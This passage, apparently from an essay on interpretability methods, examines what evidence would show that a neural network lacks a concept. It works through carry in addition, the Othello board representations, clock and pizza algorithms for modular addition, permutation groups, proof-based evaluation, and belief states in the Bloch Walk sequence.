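Jiang's results suggest that deleting a small subspace may leave other copies of the information intact, and Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. So the deletion alone would be inconclusive, but together with the layout of the plane and the absurd alternatives, it makes a good case that Llama doesn't store a working carry in this plane.

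Sutter and colleagues suspect that other methods have similar problems. For example, a sparse autoencoder might merge a discriminative direction and a steering direction into one feature. They want researchers to check what flexible maps find, but they don't recommend giving up such maps.

### What a claim of absence needs

Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that Llama adds without carrying, even though rotations couldn't find the carry and the map that did find it was misleading. They point out that the model could still represent the carry non-linearly. Showing that Llama doesn't carry would take much more evidence.

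Researchers who search a network for a carry and find none would need to show that their method can find one when it is there. They could build a network that adds by carrying, scramble its hidden state with a random rotation, and run the same search with the same number of examples. Success on a small, simple network would not be enough, because the carry in a large model might be fainter or share its directions with many other variables. To measure how weak a signal the method can detect, they could also hide carries of different strengths in a model similar in size to the one they studied.

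A claim of absence also has to name the class of maps it covers. Experiments can support the claim that no rotation of this layer puts the carry in one coordinate, but "Llama has no carry" covers every possible code, including ones nobody has tried. A broader class makes a negative result more informative, until the class is so broad that a suitable map is bound to exist. A reasonable class would include any code the next few layers could read, and the positive control should include examples of those codes.

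The search has to cover the places where the carry might be. In the addition experiments, the maps operated on the last token of the sum, but a model could compute the carry at an earlier token and use it there. A model could also store the carry three times and use the majority value. Changing any single copy would then never change the answer, so an experimenter who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used none of them. Changing two at once would change the answer and show that the network does use them.

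The test inputs must also distinguish carrying from other explanations of the model's behaviour. The sums 27 + 64 and 31 + 60 are both 91, but only 27 + 64 needs a carry. If Llama uses a state that represents the carry, copying that state from 31 + 60 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer to 81. A state that tracks only the total would be the same for both sums, so copying it would not change the answer. When two sums differ in both carry and total, a swap could produce the predicted answer by copying the total instead of the carry. Fine-tuning and unfamiliar inputs, such as longer sums, can provide further evidence.

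An early attempt to test for concepts systematically shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts into four tests. They used synthetic images in 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a kind of edge. A class might consist of fuzzy ovals in a ring, for example. The tests were:

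- **Grounded:** the system's label changes when the relevant feature of the image changes.
- **Token of a type:** one procedure recognises "oval" in the hidden state for every image that contains ovals, whatever the layout or edge.
- **Modular:** deleting "oval" from the hidden state leaves "fuzzy" and "ring" intact.
- **Causal:** deleting "oval" reduces the system to chance on classes defined by ovals and makes no difference to the others.

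They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on other images. The networks did well on the first three tests, but their results on causality were poor or unclear. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the networks contained orderly representations of "oval" and "ring" that did not determine the labels the networks gave.

Incomplete deletion could also make a network that uses the concept appear to fail the causal test. Lovering and Pavlick used iterative nullspace projection but reported results after the first round, which removes only the most prominent direction. This could stop one probe from finding the concept while the classifier that assigns the labels still gets it from elsewhere, as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice.

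Lovering and Pavlick's tests apply to a whole system, which includes the network, the probe that detects a concept, and the procedure that deletes it. They point out that when one system fails, another with exactly the same internal representations but a different probe or deletion procedure might pass.

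## Networks for which two descriptions were compared

Researchers have compared two descriptions of trained networks in detail in four cases, which involve the board game Othello, addition on a circle of numbers, combining permutations, and predicting random sequences. In the Othello network, linear probes could not distinguish black discs from white ones, but they easily identified which discs belonged to the player about to move. The choice of feature to probe for can therefore matter as much as the probe's design. Only the addition networks provide good evidence that a network lacks something mentioned in one of its descriptions, namely a step in a calculation.

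### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, one player places black discs on an eight-by-eight board and the other places white ones. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the moves of 20 million randomly played games. The network received only the names of the squares, such as "A4", and had to predict a legal next move. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

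Memorising games can't explain this result. When Li and colleagues trained the network without any games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

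Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
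| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

About half the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised the empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

Whose turn it is converts one set of labels into the other. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. For each square, let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 if the square is empty, and let r be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Then

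r = t · c and c = t · r.

For example, a white disc on Black's turn has c = −1 and t = 1, so r = −1, which means "yours". If Black then moves without flipping it, the disc is still white, but t is now −1 and r is 1, so the disc is "mine".

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description of the board into the other without losing information, so this is a translation. It is closely related to the translation between circuits M and M\*. An occupied square is black if "this disc is mine" and "Black is about to move" are both true or both false, just as B2 is 1 if D1 equals D2. No linear function can make that comparison, which explains why the linear probe for colour failed. If the researchers had probed only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and a linear probe would have found both.

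Both descriptions also passed a causal test. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until their non-linear probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the network's top choices matched the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues instead added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden states. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

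These interventions aren't evidence for one description over the other, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing its owner. The better argument for "mine" and "yours" is that one fixed vector works for both players, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse direction after every move. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the current one, attended only to moves by the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's.

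The network therefore seems to encode the board without a single direction for "this disc is black" that works on every turn. This doesn't prove that it lacks the concept, since its hidden states still determine each disc's colour. It may well not need colour itself, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. But the studies didn't test whether any part of the network combines "mine" with whose turn it is to compute a disc's colour.

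The choice of labels can also decide whether a representation counts as linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, while someone who started from Newton's law might think squared distance was the natural quantity to look for.

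### Local rules on the Othello board

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. They recorded the earliest layer in which their probes read the whole board correctly, and the earliest layer whose provisional output listed all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves sometimes came first, increasingly so towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game gave an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit, which shows that the network still used the board.

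*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for such local rules in individual neurons. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. For example, one rule might be that A4 is a legal move if A4 is empty, B4 is "yours" and C4 is "mine".

A list of 960 rules could fully describe legal play in Othello, with one rule for each combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. A move is legal exactly when at least one of the rules for its square applies. No rule refers to the board as a whole, so the list might seem to show that a network built from such rules has no model of the board.

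But every rule refers to particular squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", so the list depends on the concepts that Nanda and colleagues' probes found. The decision trees were likewise checked against probes for the state of the board, flipped discs and the square just played. If the network works this way, the local rules describe it in finer detail but do not replace a description in terms of the board.

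The rules do count against the stronger claim that the network keeps one consistent board and runs a single general procedure on it. As with addition by rules of thumb, the answer depends on which concept is meant. A network can have a reliable state for "B4 is mine" without having anything that corresponds to the rules of Othello. Fine-tuning experiments by Vafa and colleagues also suggest that some of what an Othello network learns is organised around legal moves.

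The evidence for the squares themselves comes from more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven kinds of language model trained on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concludes that the results are more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

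### The clock and the pizza

The black/white description and the "mine"/"yours" description are two readings of one mechanism. In modular addition, by contrast, researchers have claimed to find different mechanisms that give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59.

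The most closely analysed networks represent each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w is a fixed angle. A clock face does the same with twelve numbers spaced 30° apart.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It can't do this by adding the points, so it multiplies their coordinates, using two identities from trigonometry:

- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
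- sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right direction in both cases. A network can double it approximately by using absolute values, because |cos u| − |sin u| is close to cos 2u. The score for an answer c is then

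|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. The clock algorithm adds the angles of 10 and 3, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm averages the points at those two angles, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), to get about (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

The midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, though, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. If two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre itself, so it doesn't determine their sum. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but it has near ones. The pizza network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while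 the clock network got every sum right.

Two measurements separate the algorithms:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a small change to each number's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, affects an answer's score. In the pizza algorithm, the same change has the same effect on either embedding, because only their average matters. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the algorithm multiplies them. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two effects.
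- **Distance irrelevance** tests whether the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. If the score depended only on the difference, the result would be 0.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. Attention, which controls how much each input contributes to the next step, was constant in one and learnable in the other. Learnable attention gave the second network a way to multiply its inputs.

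| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that the network with constant attention used the pizza algorithm and the one with learned attention used the clock. In further networks that ranged gradually from constant to learned attention, the algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Other networks found different solutions, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, as both algorithms do.

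The two algorithms are not translations of each other. On the clock face, 10 + 3 and 12 + 1 both give 1, so the clock algorithm reaches the same point for both sums. The pizza algorithm reaches two different midpoints, both at 15° but one 0.26 from the centre and the other 0.97, so no invertible map could turn the clock's single point into both of them. The algorithms are also equivalent only in their final answers. The correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers being added in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm, so someone could tell them apart from the scores without looking inside the network.

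### A missing multiplication

The measurements on the network with constant attention are good evidence that it does not multiply the coordinates of its two inputs, a step in the clock algorithm. Its gradients are almost perfectly symmetric, which they should not be if it multiplied those coordinates. Also, when Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

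This evidence comes from measurements for which the two algorithms predict different results, not from the pizza algorithm giving the right sums. Zhong and colleagues ruled out only the clock's multiplication, and the network still has the sum. After doubling the angle, the pizza algorithm even contains the clock's point, shrunk by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs.

It is less certain that the other network uses the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the two networks from Zhong and colleagues' files, grouped the neurons that belonged to the same circle, and examined the total input to each neuron for all the pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs.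 Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as expected from averaging, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on the rim. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly to numbers that were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had linked to the pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support this with a theorem. Suppose that each neuron's input has the form

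cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q),

where p and q are fixed offsets that vary from neuron to neuron with the same distribution. If p always equals q, the neurons' inputs form a disc. Otherwise, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They never form the clock's circle. The researchers report that trained networks meet these conditions with overwhelming probability, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

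An earlier paper on the same networks, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), gives both the same coarser description, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the pizza network, one group of neurons responds similarly to numbers about four apart, which narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates. Other groups have different spacings, and all the groups together leave one answer.

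The disc makes it doubtful that the second network follows the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues described it, but it doesn't explain the large differences they measured. The networks could share a coarser description and still differ in detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, one learning method with many implementations. Both sides agree that the network with constant attention averages its inputs, so the evidence against multiplication in that network holds whichever side is right about the second one.

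The pizza description also left out how one part of the network doubled the angle. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing that part's outputs for every possible input, which didn't explain how it worked. The later paper explains it as numerical integration, in which a sum of many terms approximates the area under a curve.

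### Permutations as matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, roughly a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network can learn to take two rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Researchers have given two competing accounts of how networks do this. Unlike the accounts in Zhong and colleagues' work, both describe the same kind of network.

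In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. The simplest matrices for S5 have five rows and five columns. If a rearrangement moves the object in position 2 to position 4, its matrix has a 1 in row 4 of column 2 and 0s in the rest of that column. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with four lines of evidence and extracted matrices of the combined operation from the network's activations.

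In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) argued instead that the network works with cosets, equal-sized sets into which a group divides. One coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in position 2 to position 4. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in position 2 to position 5, and the second moves the object in position 5 to position 4. The answer must then belong to that coset, which leaves 24 candidates out of 120. Tracking a second object leaves six, a third leaves two, and a fourth leaves one. They concluded that their networks used cosets to solve the task perfectly for S5 and for S6, the 720 rearrangements of six objects.

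In this simple example, the two descriptions contain the same information, and to that extent they are translations of each other. The 5 × 5 matrix has a 1 in row 4, column 2 exactly when the rearrangement belongs to the corresponding coset, so the matrix records which of 25 cosets the rearrangement belongs to. But multiplying matrices and intersecting sets are different procedures, and the researchers disagreed about which one the network follows, so the second description was a rival account of the mechanism.

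Stander and colleagues couldn't settle which description was correct by checking more answers, because S5 has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs and they could test them all. They still warn that more than one theory can fit the observations, and that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until it has been tested thoroughly.

### Judging explanations by proofs

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared such accounts by turning each into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If an explanation correctly describes a regular pattern in the weights, a proof can use the pattern to cover many pairs at once. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also prove its accuracy, but this takes no understanding and quickly becomes impractical for larger groups.

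Real weights never fit a pattern perfectly, so the proof has to allow for the differences. Suppose an idealised version of the network always scores the right answer at least 3 points above any other. If the real weights can change that gap by at most 2 points, the right answer still scores highest every time, which proves 100% accuracy. If they could change it by 4 points, the proof would guarantee nothing, even though the network might still be perfect. An explanation that leaves out an important part of the weights will therefore give a weak guarantee or need a long calculation to compensate.

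Wu and colleagues' own account did better on this test than the earlier ones for S4 and S5, because it gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. They argue that neither the matrix account nor the coset account fully explains how the networks behave.

A test of this kind also accounts for the work of translation, because if a description is far from the network's actual weights, the proof has to include converting one into the other. A complete lookup table gives the right answer for every pair but does badly on the test because it saves no work. This seems to me one of the better ways to avoid choosing a limit on translations by hand, at least for networks small enough to prove things about.

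The test still doesn't show that a concept is absent. A poor bound means an explanation is incomplete or nobody has found a good proof from it. Neither would show that the network has no matrices or no cosets. A good bound also doesn't prove an explanation is unique, since another description might do equally well.

### Sequences with a small "quantum" description

The last comparison concerns what a network keeps track of when it predicts a random sequence. A standard classical model of such a sequence is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the current state, but can work out the probability of each state. These probabilities are called the observer's belief, and they are all the observer needs to predict future tokens.

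For some sequences, any classical model of this type needs infinitely many hidden states, while a model based on the mathematics of quantum physics needs only a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary neural networks on such a sequence, which they call the Bloch Walk. It has four tokens, 0 to 3. The belief is a point in a disc, which we can write as two numbers, x and z. For the settings they used, their equations give these probabilities for the next token:

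| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1 + 0.275z)/4 |
| 1 | (1 − 0.275z)/4 |
| 2 | (1 + 0.275x)/4 |
| 3 | (1 − 0.275x)/4 |

After a 0, the numbers change as follows:

- new z = (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z)
- new x = −0.96x/(1 + 0.275z)

After a 1, the signs of both 0.275s are reversed. Tokens 2 and 3 work the same way, with x and z exchanged.

At the start, x and z are both 0, so each token has a probability of 25%. If the first token is 0, z rises to 0.275, and another 0 has a probability of 26.9%. If the next token is 2, x becomes 0.275 and z becomes −0.264, so the probability of a 0 falls to 23.2%. However long the sequence gets, an observer needs only x and z to predict the rest.

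Riechers and colleagues tested whether a linear map plus a constant could turn the networks' activations into these points. For comparison, they used a classical model that uses only the last three tokens, which for the Bloch Walk gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible contexts. They measured how well the map preserved the angles between beliefs, with an R² of 1 being perfect. They did the same for two other sequences, Mess3 and the Moon process. Mess3 has an exact classical model with three states. The Moon process has no finite classical or quantum model, but it has a three-dimensional model from a more general family that physicists call post-quantum.

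| Sequence | Smallest exact model | R² for that model | R² for the three-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | classical | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | post-quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks were a poor fit for the smallest models. For the Bloch Walk, the fitting error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training. Transformers and several types of recurrent network showed the same pattern.

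These results are good evidence that the networks arrange their activations like the beliefs of the smallest model. They don't show that classical descriptions in general fit the networks poorly. The three-token model also did worse than the best model on Mess3, which is a classical sequence. The three-token model is only an approximation, so the comparison with the qubit model is between models that make different predictions.

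An exact classical model of the Bloch Walk would need infinitely many states. One way to build it is to give a separate state to every point (x, z) that an observer's belief can reach. This model would predict exactly the same sequences, but it would be a translation, because its states would be the same points under another name. The word "quantum" can be removed just as easily, since the rules above use only ordinary arithmetic. The pair of numbers and how they change stay the same when the vocabulary changes.

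Accurate prediction also guarantees part of the result for the Bloch Walk. The difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 is about 0.137z, and the difference between those of 2 and 3 is about 0.137x, so both x and z can be calculated from the network's outputs. The difference between the logarithms of the first two probabilities is nearly proportional to z, and a network with the usual last step computes that difference as a linear function of its final hidden state. Any such network that predicts the Bloch Walk accurately must therefore represent x and z almost linearly by its last layer.

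This shows that the information is both present in that layer and used, even though Riechers and colleagues ran no interventions, because changing z there along the direction the output depends on must change the probabilities of 0 and 1. It doesn't show how earlier layers compute x and z, and a network could keep a record of recent tokens in those layers while still giving the same predictions. The poor fit of the three-token model suggests that the networks don't store the last three tokens in the form that model would use. But Riechers and colleagues tested only linear maps, so the networks might still store those tokens in another form.
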